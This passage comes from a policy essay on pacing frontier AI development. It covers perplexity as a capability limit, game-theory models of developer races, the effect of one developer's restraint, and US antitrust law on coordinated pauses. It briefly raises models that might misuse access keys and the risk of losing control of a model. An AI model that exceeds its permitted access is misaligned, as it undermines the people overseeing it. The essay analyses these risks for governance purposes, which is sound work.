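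Both models gave the whole passage the same probability. Yet under a common limit of 0.9, developer A would have to stop and developer B could continue. A developer might return to the permitted side of the limit by switching to longer tokens, without making its model less capable.

This may affect even OpenAI's figures. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the company may not have corrected its chart for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O'Shei, 2026) treats perplexity's dependence on the tokenizer as one of the main engineering obstacles to a shared limit.

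Developers can solve this part fairly easily by dividing the total loss by something that doesn't depend on tokens, such as the number of characters. If the passage has 1,000 characters, both models have a loss of 0.2 per character.

Differences in training data are much harder to remove. OpenAI's test text is its own code, and a model trained on a lot of similar code will predict it well. Another developer's model, trained on more medical literature, might score worse but answer questions about viruses more accurately. OpenAI also could not simply give its rivals the test text, because that would reveal its trade secrets and the text might end up in their training data. An outside body could test every model on a secret collection of code, scientific papers and ordinary prose, but somebody would still have to decide how much each kind of text should count.

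Pachocki acknowledges that different data makes comparison difficult, but Mint's *Explained* reports that he believes developers can find "transferable ways" to compare their models if they commit to transparency. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reported that no such measurements from other developers were available by early December. PYMNTS cites Microsoft's AI chief as saying that different developers' scores are not directly comparable.

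Another weakness he admits is that the lowest possible loss is unknown. Text is never completely predictable, since even a perfect model could not predict with certainty which name a programmer will choose for a new variable. If the unavoidable loss on OpenAI's code is 0.60, lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable loss. If the unavoidable loss is 0.30, the same step removes only about a sixth. Near the lowest possible loss, a tiny drop could mean a large jump in ability, so equally spaced limits would become more and more permissive.

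The shape of OpenAI's curve is also uncertain. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that the shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, because OpenAI concedes that it used only a small amount of held-out data.

### Gains after pretraining

A more basic objection is that perplexity doesn't reflect anything developers do to a model after pretraining. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without improving their perplexity.

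OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Mowshowitz infers that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from reasoning and other work after pretraining. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stay near GPT-4's score, they could have made most of that progress without breaking the agreement. Pretraining became important again with GPT-5.3, and scores have improved a great deal since, so a limit would constrain OpenAI more today than in 2023.

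Pachocki's partial answer is that if later training only draws out abilities that pretraining has already created, a limit on pretraining also indirectly limits what a developer can get out of a model. But developers took years to draw reasoning out of models at roughly GPT-4's level, and nobody knows how much ability is still hidden in current ones. A developer that reached the limit would also have a strong incentive to move its computing power into reinforcement learning, so the agreement might slow pretraining without slowing AI as a whole.

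Perplexity also does not measure how a model will behave. O'Shei writes that it "cannot tell you what an agent will do when handed an API key", a password that lets software use an online service. Two models with the same score could use that key very differently if only one had learned to respect limits on its access. According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers say that a low score does not prove accuracy. A model can get a low score by predicting text that repeats a common mistake.

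These objections are strong against limits based on perplexity alone, but Pachocki wants limits based on "perplexity and other measurements." Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to track and set limits on. Mowshowitz acknowledges that it leaves out at least half of what matters, but still wants every developer to publish its perplexity scores.

### What else developers could measure

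Compute is the easiest alternative to compare across companies, because a calculation is the same unit everywhere. It can include reinforcement learning, which perplexity leaves out. But it doesn't account for gains in efficiency, so Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well. Tenobrus, a pseudonymous METR employee speaking personally, prefers perplexity because compute leaves out these gains, which he thinks account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

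Tests of what models can do come closest to measuring the actual dangers. O'Shei would have evaluators check, in isolated environments, whether models complete tasks, stay within their permissions and behave safely. Anthropic also prefers capability tests, though Mowshowitz complains that it hasn't named a specific one for developers to share. To set a common limit, the tests would have to be the same for every developer, with the same rules for scoring cheating and the same effort to draw out a model's abilities. Evaluators would also have to replace the tests as models mastered them, and each replacement would reopen the argument about where to set the limit.

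A third option is to measure the speed of AI research, as Anthropic tries to do in its threshold for automated research. This works poorly as an early warning, because research has to speed up before anyone can observe the change. People also disagree about what causes a speedup. The perplexity of OpenAI's models improved much faster in 2026, and the company attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation. A limit on the overall speed of progress might already have stopped OpenAI, even if a limit on AI's own contribution would not have.

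Perplexity may be more useful for measuring how fast models improve than for setting a fixed ceiling. Mowshowitz argues that, at first, the change in scores between a single developer's own models matters most. Those changes can be comparable across developers even when the scores are not. If the two developers with different tokens each reduce their total loss on the passage from 200 to 190, developer A's score falls from 0.80 to 0.76 and developer B's from 1.00 to 0.95, a 5% improvement for both.

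Developers could therefore agree to limit the percentage by which their models' loss on a shared text may fall in a year, without first agreeing on how to divide text into tokens. Such a rule would fit Amodei's idea of pacing better than Pachocki's idea of a fixed limit. It would not cover progress made after pretraining, so developers would need a second rule, probably based on tests of what their models can do.

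## Does one developer's restraint reduce the risk?

Even if developers agreed on a measure of danger, one might stop at the limit while the others carried on. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that a single developer's pause "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. It added that everyone could be less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, agrees that a lone pause would accomplish little. He points to the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which asked every developer to stop training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused.

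The argument that one developer's restraint doesn't reduce the risk depends on assuming that rivals won't slow down in response, and that the danger stays about the same if they don't. Either assumption could be wrong even if the other is right.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two equally advanced developers, A and B, each choose between pausing and racing. The numbers below stand for how good each outcome is for a developer, counting its profits, its influence and the chance of a catastrophe that would hurt it too.

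| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4 for each | 0 for A, 5 for B |
| **A races** | 5 for A, 0 for B | 2 for each |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by pausing and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same goes for B, so they both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by both pausing. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* made this comparison after the employees' petition in July.

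Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 3 to A, perhaps because customers and officials would turn against the one company that refused to stop. A then prefers to pause if B pauses and to race if B races. If B pauses with probability p, A can expect 4p from pausing and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing. Pausing is better when 4p is more than 2 + p, so p must be above two-thirds.

The more developers there are, the more reliable each must be for a pause to hold. Suppose A has four rivals, and the pause fails if any one of them keeps racing. If each complies independently with probability q, all four comply with probability q⁴, which exceeds two-thirds only if q is about 90% or more. If q is 80%, all four comply only 41% of the time.

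A pause can hold even when racing alone is worth 5, if cheating is likely enough to be detected. Suppose that B notices A's cheating with probability d and resumes racing soon enough that A ends up with 2. Cheating is then worth 5(1 − d) + 2d, or 5 − 3d. If d is above one-third, that is less than the 4 A gets by keeping to the pause. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a harsher penalty, in which customers reject a developer's products if others catch it ignoring safety, so it earns nothing. With that penalty, a detection probability above one-fifth would be enough to deter cheating in this example.

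These payoffs are illustrative. The real ones depend on how much a lead is worth, how long it lasts, how much a developer loses by pausing alone, how likely a catastrophe is if everyone races, and how quickly developers notice that a rival has broken a commitment. Executives act on their beliefs about these factors, and those beliefs may be wrong.

There is a little evidence about what they believe. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. If they meant it, they are in the version of the game where racing alone has a payoff of 3, and the obstacle is a lack of trust. But an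 executive gives up nothing by saying this while the condition is unmet.

### What research on AI races adds

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three were at OpenAI, identifies five conditions for cooperation, which match the five numbers in the example. Developers are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other (a high p), gain a lot from cooperating (the 4), lose a lot if nobody cooperates (the 2), gain little by exploiting others' restraint (the 5 or 3), and lose little when others exploit theirs (the 0). Changing one of these numbers can change whether A pauses. If pausing alone were worth 1 instead of 0, and racing alone were worth 3, A would pause if B was more than 50% likely to pause.

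Askell and colleagues also doubt that being first is always valuable. A later entrant can build on the leader's research and avoid its mistakes, and AI development may be a race without a finish line. Anthropic's history partly supports them. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that delaying the first Claude model in 2022 had "real commercial consequences." Four years later, investors valued the company at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company survived losing its lead, but its restraint didn't prevent a race, which OpenAI started with ChatGPT.

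Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) explains why caution is more likely to lose a developer the race when its lead is narrow. In their model, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises, each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Cutting safety makes a team faster, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster.

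Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The runner-up can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning safely is worth 1 to each team, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them. The runner-up therefore expects about s − Δ if it overtakes and (1 − e)s if it doesn't. It stays behind as long as

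s ≤ Δ / e

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a leading team can use its lead to be more careful, but if it is more careful than the lead allows, a less careful team wins. With a lead of 0.3 and a rival that considers losing as bad as a disaster (e = 1), the leader's safety level can be at most 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If the rival considers losing half as bad as a disaster, the leader's safety level can rise to 0.6. More teams and more enmity can increase the danger. So can teams knowing more about each other's capabilities, which surprised the three researchers.

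Their teams choose only once, so they cannot respond to each other's restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. A safety threshold rises steadily as research advances, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the more advanced firm passes it. Whether the firms race depends on the disaster rate they would face, compared with two cutoffs:

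- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
- Between that and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the firms' expectations of each other decide the outcome.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the fastest possible AI development, α is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case at 0.9, where both outcomes are possible. A leader that slows down temporarily while its rival keeps racing gets about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, so racing is the better choice against a rival that never slows. Slowing down is the better choice if the rival would reciprocate.

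*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, a catastrophe hurts the winner and the loser alike, so the fear of coming second outweighs the danger, and both players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is always the best response, partly because racing makes an opponent more likely to race. The main disagreement is over whether one player's restraint can change what the other does.

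Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide new capabilities until it deploys them can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, so a race could gradually destroy the conditions for ending it. But openness can also discourage an early stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent, a firm that can quickly see whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait and stop second. When trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection can therefore make an early stop less likely, until detection is fast enough to remove the advantage of waiting.

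People behave somewhat like this in experiments. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants repeatedly chose between safe development and faster, better-paid unsafe development. Their attitude to risk, their opponents' behaviour and the fear of falling behind all helped push them towards the unsafe option. But the risk was private, so the experiment is weak evidence about how developers would treat a catastrophe that threatened everyone.

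### One careful developer among several

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) estimates how much a lone developer's restraint would achieve. Gan models three equal developers during the period in which AI progresses from automating coding to outperforming human scientists in every field. When they race, each uses half its computing power to make its models more capable, the period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If all three followed the common rule that is best for them as a group, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

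Gan then lets one developer hold back while the other two choose their best response:

| Restrained developer's share of compute spent on capabilities | Rivals' share | Chance of catastrophe if it acts alone | Chance if all three do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (racing) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

A developer acting alone achieves only 27% to 30% of the risk reduction that a common rule would. In this model, a lone pause still lowers the risk from 75% to 57%, so it does more than change which developer leads.

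Most of that fall comes from how Gan calculates the probability, which is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard. When all three developers race, H is about 1.39 and each contributes a third of it. If one developer almost stopped and its rivals did not react, H would drop to about 0.94 and the probability to 61%. The rivals' slowdown accounts for only the last four percentage points of the fall.

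They slow down so little because they want to win. A racing developer in the model accepts another month of delay only if this reduces H by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of developers, r the monthly discount rate, κ how much arriving early improves the odds of winning, and π the prize's share of the industry's value. With three developers, r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this comes to about 0.083. Under a common rule, 0.0025 would be enough, because nobody can win the prize by going faster. If the prize were smaller relative to what each company keeps anyway, rivals might even respond to a small slowdown by speeding up.

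The figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the value of κ that makes racing developers spend half their computing power on capabilities. If the starting figure is 25% instead, the difference between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

Adding up each developer's hazard makes sense for loss of control. Every company that trains a powerful model could make its own mistake, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in, so having one company fewer reduces the chances of disaster. But in Fudenberg and Koh's models, only the most advanced model matters, so a developer in second place achieves nothing directly by pausing, and a leader that pauses reduces the danger only until a rival catches up. This is close to Anthropic's argument, and it fits best if the main danger is that somebody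 will build a model that nobody can control, and the other developers would build it soon anyway.

Misuse is different because an attacker needs only one developer to release a suitable model. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the underlying problem the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each take an action that affects everyone, the one who most underestimates the harm is likely to take it. This happens even if they aren't competing and all want the same thing.

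Suppose five developers can each publish the weights of a model that would help terrorists, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If one developer never makes this mistake, the chance falls only to 34%. Changing the developers' payoffs would not remove these errors. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give weight to the others' judgement before acting alone. Here, that would mean not publishing if most of the other developers thought the model too dangerous.

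### How long a lead lasts

A developer that withholds a model from potential attackers delays them until someone else offers a similar one. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and that Chinese developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute puts that lag at four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks.

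These figures are hard to reconcile fully, since Chinese companies make several of the leading open-weight models. The explanation may be that open models do relatively well on standard tests but less well in practical use. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead over China is even larger than Amodei does, especially if China had to advance the frontier itself instead of following. For a developer deciding whether to withhold a model, the shortest relevant gap matters most, which is usually the one to another American company.

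Claude Mythos Preview is the best test case so far. In April 2026, while Anthropic was restricting access to it, it became the first model to complete a particular network-attack test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the same test in May. On this measure, only Anthropic had the capability for about a month.

The real head start was probably somewhat longer. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." A model that completes an attack for testers may also refuse to help an ordinary customer, so GPT-5.5 did not necessarily give attackers the same ability in May. But Anthropic could no longer keep the capability scarce by itself, and from then on public safety also depended on OpenAI's safeguards.

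How much a head start of one or four months helps defenders depends on how fast they work. Suppose Anthropic's partners used Mythos to find many flaws, and software makers released repairs immediately. If users installed half of the outstanding repairs each month, 50% of the flaws would remain unrepaired after one month and 6% after four. If they installed only a tenth each month, 90% would remain after one month and 66% after four. A short head start would therefore help a cloud company that updates its servers automatically much more than an organisation that installs updates slowly.

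A few months' delay probably helps less against biological weapons, because better vaccines and laboratories that can detect an outbreak early take years to develop. One developer's restraint would help mainly if other developers used the time to build stronger safeguards before releasing similar models.

### Whether rivals copied the restraint

If rivals follow, one developer's restraint can reduce far more than its own share of the risk. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that other companies published similar policies within a few months of Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI also quickly matched Anthropic's promise to let in embedded evaluators. But Mowshowitz says that neither company is giving those evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

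It is harder to tell whether developers copied each other's decisions to withhold models. After Anthropic restricted Mythos in April, OpenAI reserved GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber functions for a small group in September, and Google limited initial access to Gemini 4 Argon. They may have followed Anthropic's example, but OpenAI's own test results were reason enough for its restrictions. The US government had also started to intervene in releases by then, so the order of events is weak evidence of copying.

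OpenAI's pauses in training followed its own security failures. Anthropic then postponed a training run in November without a particular incident, and The Business Times said this echoed OpenAI's delays. This could be the first time one frontier developer followed another in slowing down, though Anthropic gave its own reasons.

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when training begins. There is some independent reason to believe the company, because it had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But a rival that can't observe a pause has little reason to change its plans in response. In the two-developer game, A's restraint makes B more willing to pause only if B knows about it.

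The cost of that restraint is also uncertain. Amodei called the setbacks in Anthropic's internal and commercial launches "costly delays," according to Scripps News. Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the announcement, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy them that day because the index provider MSCI was adding the company, so the rise is poor evidence that investors expect restraint to cost little.

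Google does not seem to have slowed down. Freedom Bunker, a blog hostile to Anthropic's proposals, counted four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. All four came out before Anthropic announced its delay, so they do not show how Google will respond to it.

A developer that slows down alone may also lose some of its influence over the others, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pledge to pause. Amodei concedes that a company that isn't leading can still influence others somewhat by setting an example, and that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field. If he is right, a leader that gives up a few months of its lead keeps part of its influence and may slow its rivals slightly, even if none of them decides to pause.

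## Would a pause agreed among competitors be legal?

A pause that every leading developer joined would reduce the risk more than one developer's restraint. But the developers are competitors, and competition law limits what competitors may agree with one another. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out the most detailed plan for a joint pause in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sets out its five steps:

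1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. During the pause, researchers study the capability and developers put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume work only once they reach certain safety thresholds.

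Suppose developer A's new model fails a test because it can design a more contagious virus. Developers B and C are training models that are almost as good at biology, so they stop too, although their own models have not failed a test. All three could keep working on models that generate video. The plan is therefore narrower than a general pause, but it needs a test that every developer accepts.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to get B and C to stop:

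- Voluntary pausing: nobody has promised anything, but B and C face public pressure to stop.
- A pausing agreement: the developers sign a contract with one another. They promise to have a third party test their models, to report failures to each other and to pause.
- A mutual auditor: each developer signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor. It promises to pause if the auditor reports that its own model, or a competitor's, has failed.
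- A pausing requirement: a law or regulation obliges them to stop.

### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade." Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal in themselves, or "per se", whatever the reasons for them. These include agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output.

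If the only two bakeries in a town agreed to bake half as many loaves, customers would pay more for bread, and a court would not consider whether the bakers had a good reason. But if they agreed to share a delivery van, a court would look at the agreement's effects before deciding whether it was legal.

An agreement to pause looks like the deal to bake fewer loaves, because competitors promise not to develop or sell something. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that plaintiffs could describe a pause agreement as a restriction on output or innovation. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about college football broadcasts, the Supreme Court said that agreements to limit output are ordinarily illegal per se because they are so likely to harm competition.

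In the same case, the Court accepted that the per se rule may not fit an arrangement that judges have little experience with, or an industry that could not offer its product unless competitors agreed on some rules. Football teams, for example, have to agree on the size of the field. Developers can sell AI models without agreeing on anything, so their better argument against the per se rule is that judges have little experience with such a pause.

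The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private parties can all sue over an illegal agreement. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. If a court found that a joint pause had cost ten million subscribers $20 each by delaying a better model, the developers would owe $600 million instead of $200 million.

### The four versions in court

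A pause carries the least legal risk when each developer decides on it independently. If developer B stops after reading that developer A's model failed, the two have not agreed on anything, and American courts don't treat companies as conspirators merely because they watch each other and act alike.

An agreement to pause is the form of coordination with the most legal risk. The developers would be agreeing with each other to reduce research and supply, and a court could well find that illegal per se, meaning without weighing the agreement's benefits.

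The mutual auditor is easier to defend because an independent auditor using objective tests would decide when to pause, so the developers could not easily use the scheme for their own advantage. Felstead thinks the developers could make a reasonable case for judging the scheme under the rule of reason. But one developer would still stop selling a product because another's model had failed, so a court might see an agreement between the two, made through the auditor.

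A legal requirement solves the problem, because a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its competitors.

Some promises are hard to classify as either unilateral decisions or agreements. In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any other safety-conscious project that comes close to building AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that carrying out this promise might therefore amount to an illegal agreement, though the charter is so vague that OpenAI may never have to do so.

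Restricted releases can raise similar questions. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, a commentator's newsletter, cites an April 2026 ProMarket analysis arguing that Anthropic's Project Glasswing might violate section 1. The project's members share technical information and get exclusive access to Mythos Preview. A company acting alone can usually choose its customers, so the argument depends on what the members have agreed among themselves.

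In September 2026, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, accusing them of restraining competition by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier" (Law360, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*). According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they claim the companies coordinated to slow AI development, which could harm paying subscribers. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Collusion?* adds that the plaintiffs want governments, not companies, to set binding safety rules.

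The plaintiffs can point to the other companies' quick public support for Amodei's essay, but a company can agree with an essay without promising to hold back a product. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released stronger models within about ten weeks of the lawsuit, which makes it harder to show that subscribers lost anything. The case would be much stronger if the companies had signed a contract with dates and penalties.

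Yet a reliable pause needs a contract like that, because each developer has an incentive to cheat. It needs firm commitments, a duty to report failed tests, outside checks and consequences for anyone who breaks the deal. Felstead points out that these features also establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are. People who sue a secret cartel may spend years looking for such evidence, but here the developers would have written it down. If they kept the terms vague to reduce the legal risk, the pause would be less likely to hold.

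### Safety as a defence

Developers would defend an agreement to pause as a way to protect the public. The Supreme Court rejected that kind of defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* in 1978. The society's code of ethics banned engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lower the quality of their work and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition produces better results, so an industry could not defend itself by arguing that competition was too dangerous.

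The case for a joint pause is uncomfortably similar, because its supporters also say that competition makes developers careless. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the developers. But a collapsing bridge can also kill people who didn't hire the engineer, so the cases differ mainly in scale. A more helpful difference may be that the engineers banned price bidding on every project, safe or unsafe, whereas a coordinated pause would apply only to models like one that had failed a test.

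Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports a different view from David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division. He argues that agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition, and that the ancillary restraints doctrine protects them. Under this doctrine, courts do not automatically condemn a restriction that is part of a legitimate collaboration. Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry* contrasts such restrictions with "naked" ones, which are unconnected to any legitimate joint work.

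For example, two developers could build a biology test together and agree not to release their next models until both had been tested with it. That delay would serve the joint testing, whereas an agreement simply to release nothing before July would not be tied to any joint work.

John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the developers had created a problem for themselves by calling for a slowdown. He thinks they should have emphasised joint safety protocols, with slower releases only as a consequence. This is useful legal advice, but it would not protect every pause, because a court would still ask whether the safety work needed the delay. An open-ended halt until somebody solves alignment would be difficult to justify that way.

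The engineers' case is also an obstacle to Lawrence's argument. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of views from unnamed antitrust experts, one contributor says the case arguably prevents agencies and courts from weighing other benefits, such as safety, against harm to competition. A developer would therefore do better to argue that the pause improved the product or made its sale possible.

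A carefully designed pause might survive in court, but getting a ruling would take years of litigation. Felstead thinks this alone could deter companies from cooperating, even in ways that judges would eventually allow.

### Advance guidance

The Justice Department and the FTC could reduce the uncertainty by saying in advance how they would treat a pause. Their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors included "safety zones", in which they presumed a collaboration was lawful. One covered companies that together had no more than 20% of a market. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could take its place.

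A pause that included nearly every frontier developer would fall outside both zones, because they were for collaborations that left plenty of capable competitors outside. A pause works best when few are left out, so new guidelines would have to address pauses directly, for instance by specifying when the agencies would apply the rule of reason.

The agencies withdrew the old guidelines in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, who opposed the withdrawal as a commissioner and now chairs the FTC, said it had "left millions of businesses in the dark", according to AI Central. In February 2026 the two agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidelines and took comments until May. They were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In October the Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance. In mid-November most experts in the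 Chamber's later collection still thought guidance would be useful.

A developer could also describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The department can say that it doesn't intend to sue, say that it will sue, or decline to say. Felstead suggests that developers may have avoided asking because a refusal to answer would leave them worse off. They would need to ask long before a model failed a test, since a reply months after the failure would be useless.

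Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, seems open to questions. He said anybody at a frontier developer who wanted to discuss a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. His predecessor, Omeed Assefi, was open to "creative solutions" but stressed the need to crack down on unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

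Neither guidelines nor a letter would give complete protection. A letter states only what the department intends at the time, and a new administration can change the guidelines. Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue.

### Exemptions

In 2015, Congress passed a law that lets companies share information about cybersecurity threats and help each other deal with them without violating antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar bill for AI, the Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act, which would cover the exchange of information or assistance to prevent, investigate or reduce the risks of frontier models.

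In the virus example, this exemption would let A warn B and C about the failed test and help them check their models, but it would not clearly let all three agree to stop. According to Mondaq, the agencies' 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information also does not necessarily resolve whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

Another law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, requires courts to judge joint research projects under the rule of reason. It can also limit damages to the actual loss if the companies notify the agencies. The developers in the earlier example would then owe $200 million instead of $600 million. But the law excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of products. Felstead proposes an exception for safety pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review.

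Section 708 of the Defense Production Act may already give the President a suitable power. It allows him to approve voluntary agreements between companies to support national defence, and it gives companies that carry out those agreements a defence against antitrust claims. Felstead mentions it as a subject for further study. Using Section 708 could be quicker than creating a new exemption, but Trump would have to want a pause, and he has dismissed calls to slow down as "negative forces".

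The developers have not been clear about how much protection they need. In September Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together on safety for weeks and didn't need a waiver to talk about it, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (The Indian Express). But *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

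Lehane is probably right about ordinary conversations. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under Biden, also says that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* finds that existing rules leave more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. But these views don't establish that competitors can legally agree on when to stop training or selling models.

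Ferguson, speaking for himself, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. The regulation could keep new competitors out, and the exemption could let existing ones cooperate. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a small group of companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver."

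These objections are strongest against a broad exemption. A narrow one could require an independent test to trigger each pause, set an end date and leave the agencies free to challenge abuse. A proposal accompanying the draft Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act would let the agencies seek a court order against anticompetitive conduct that the Act would otherwise protect.

Earlier in 2026, senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). The exemption would protect companies only if it became part of the final law. By September, PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported resistance from lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies.

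The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic provides little evidence of how the agency would treat a pause. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency wants documents about security incidents, safeguards and marketing, and is looking for possible violations of consumer protection law, not a deal between the companies.

### A law that orders the pause

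Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, but that this is also the least likely to come soon. Congress had not passed an AI law by mid-October, and the main proposals would not create a coordinated pause.

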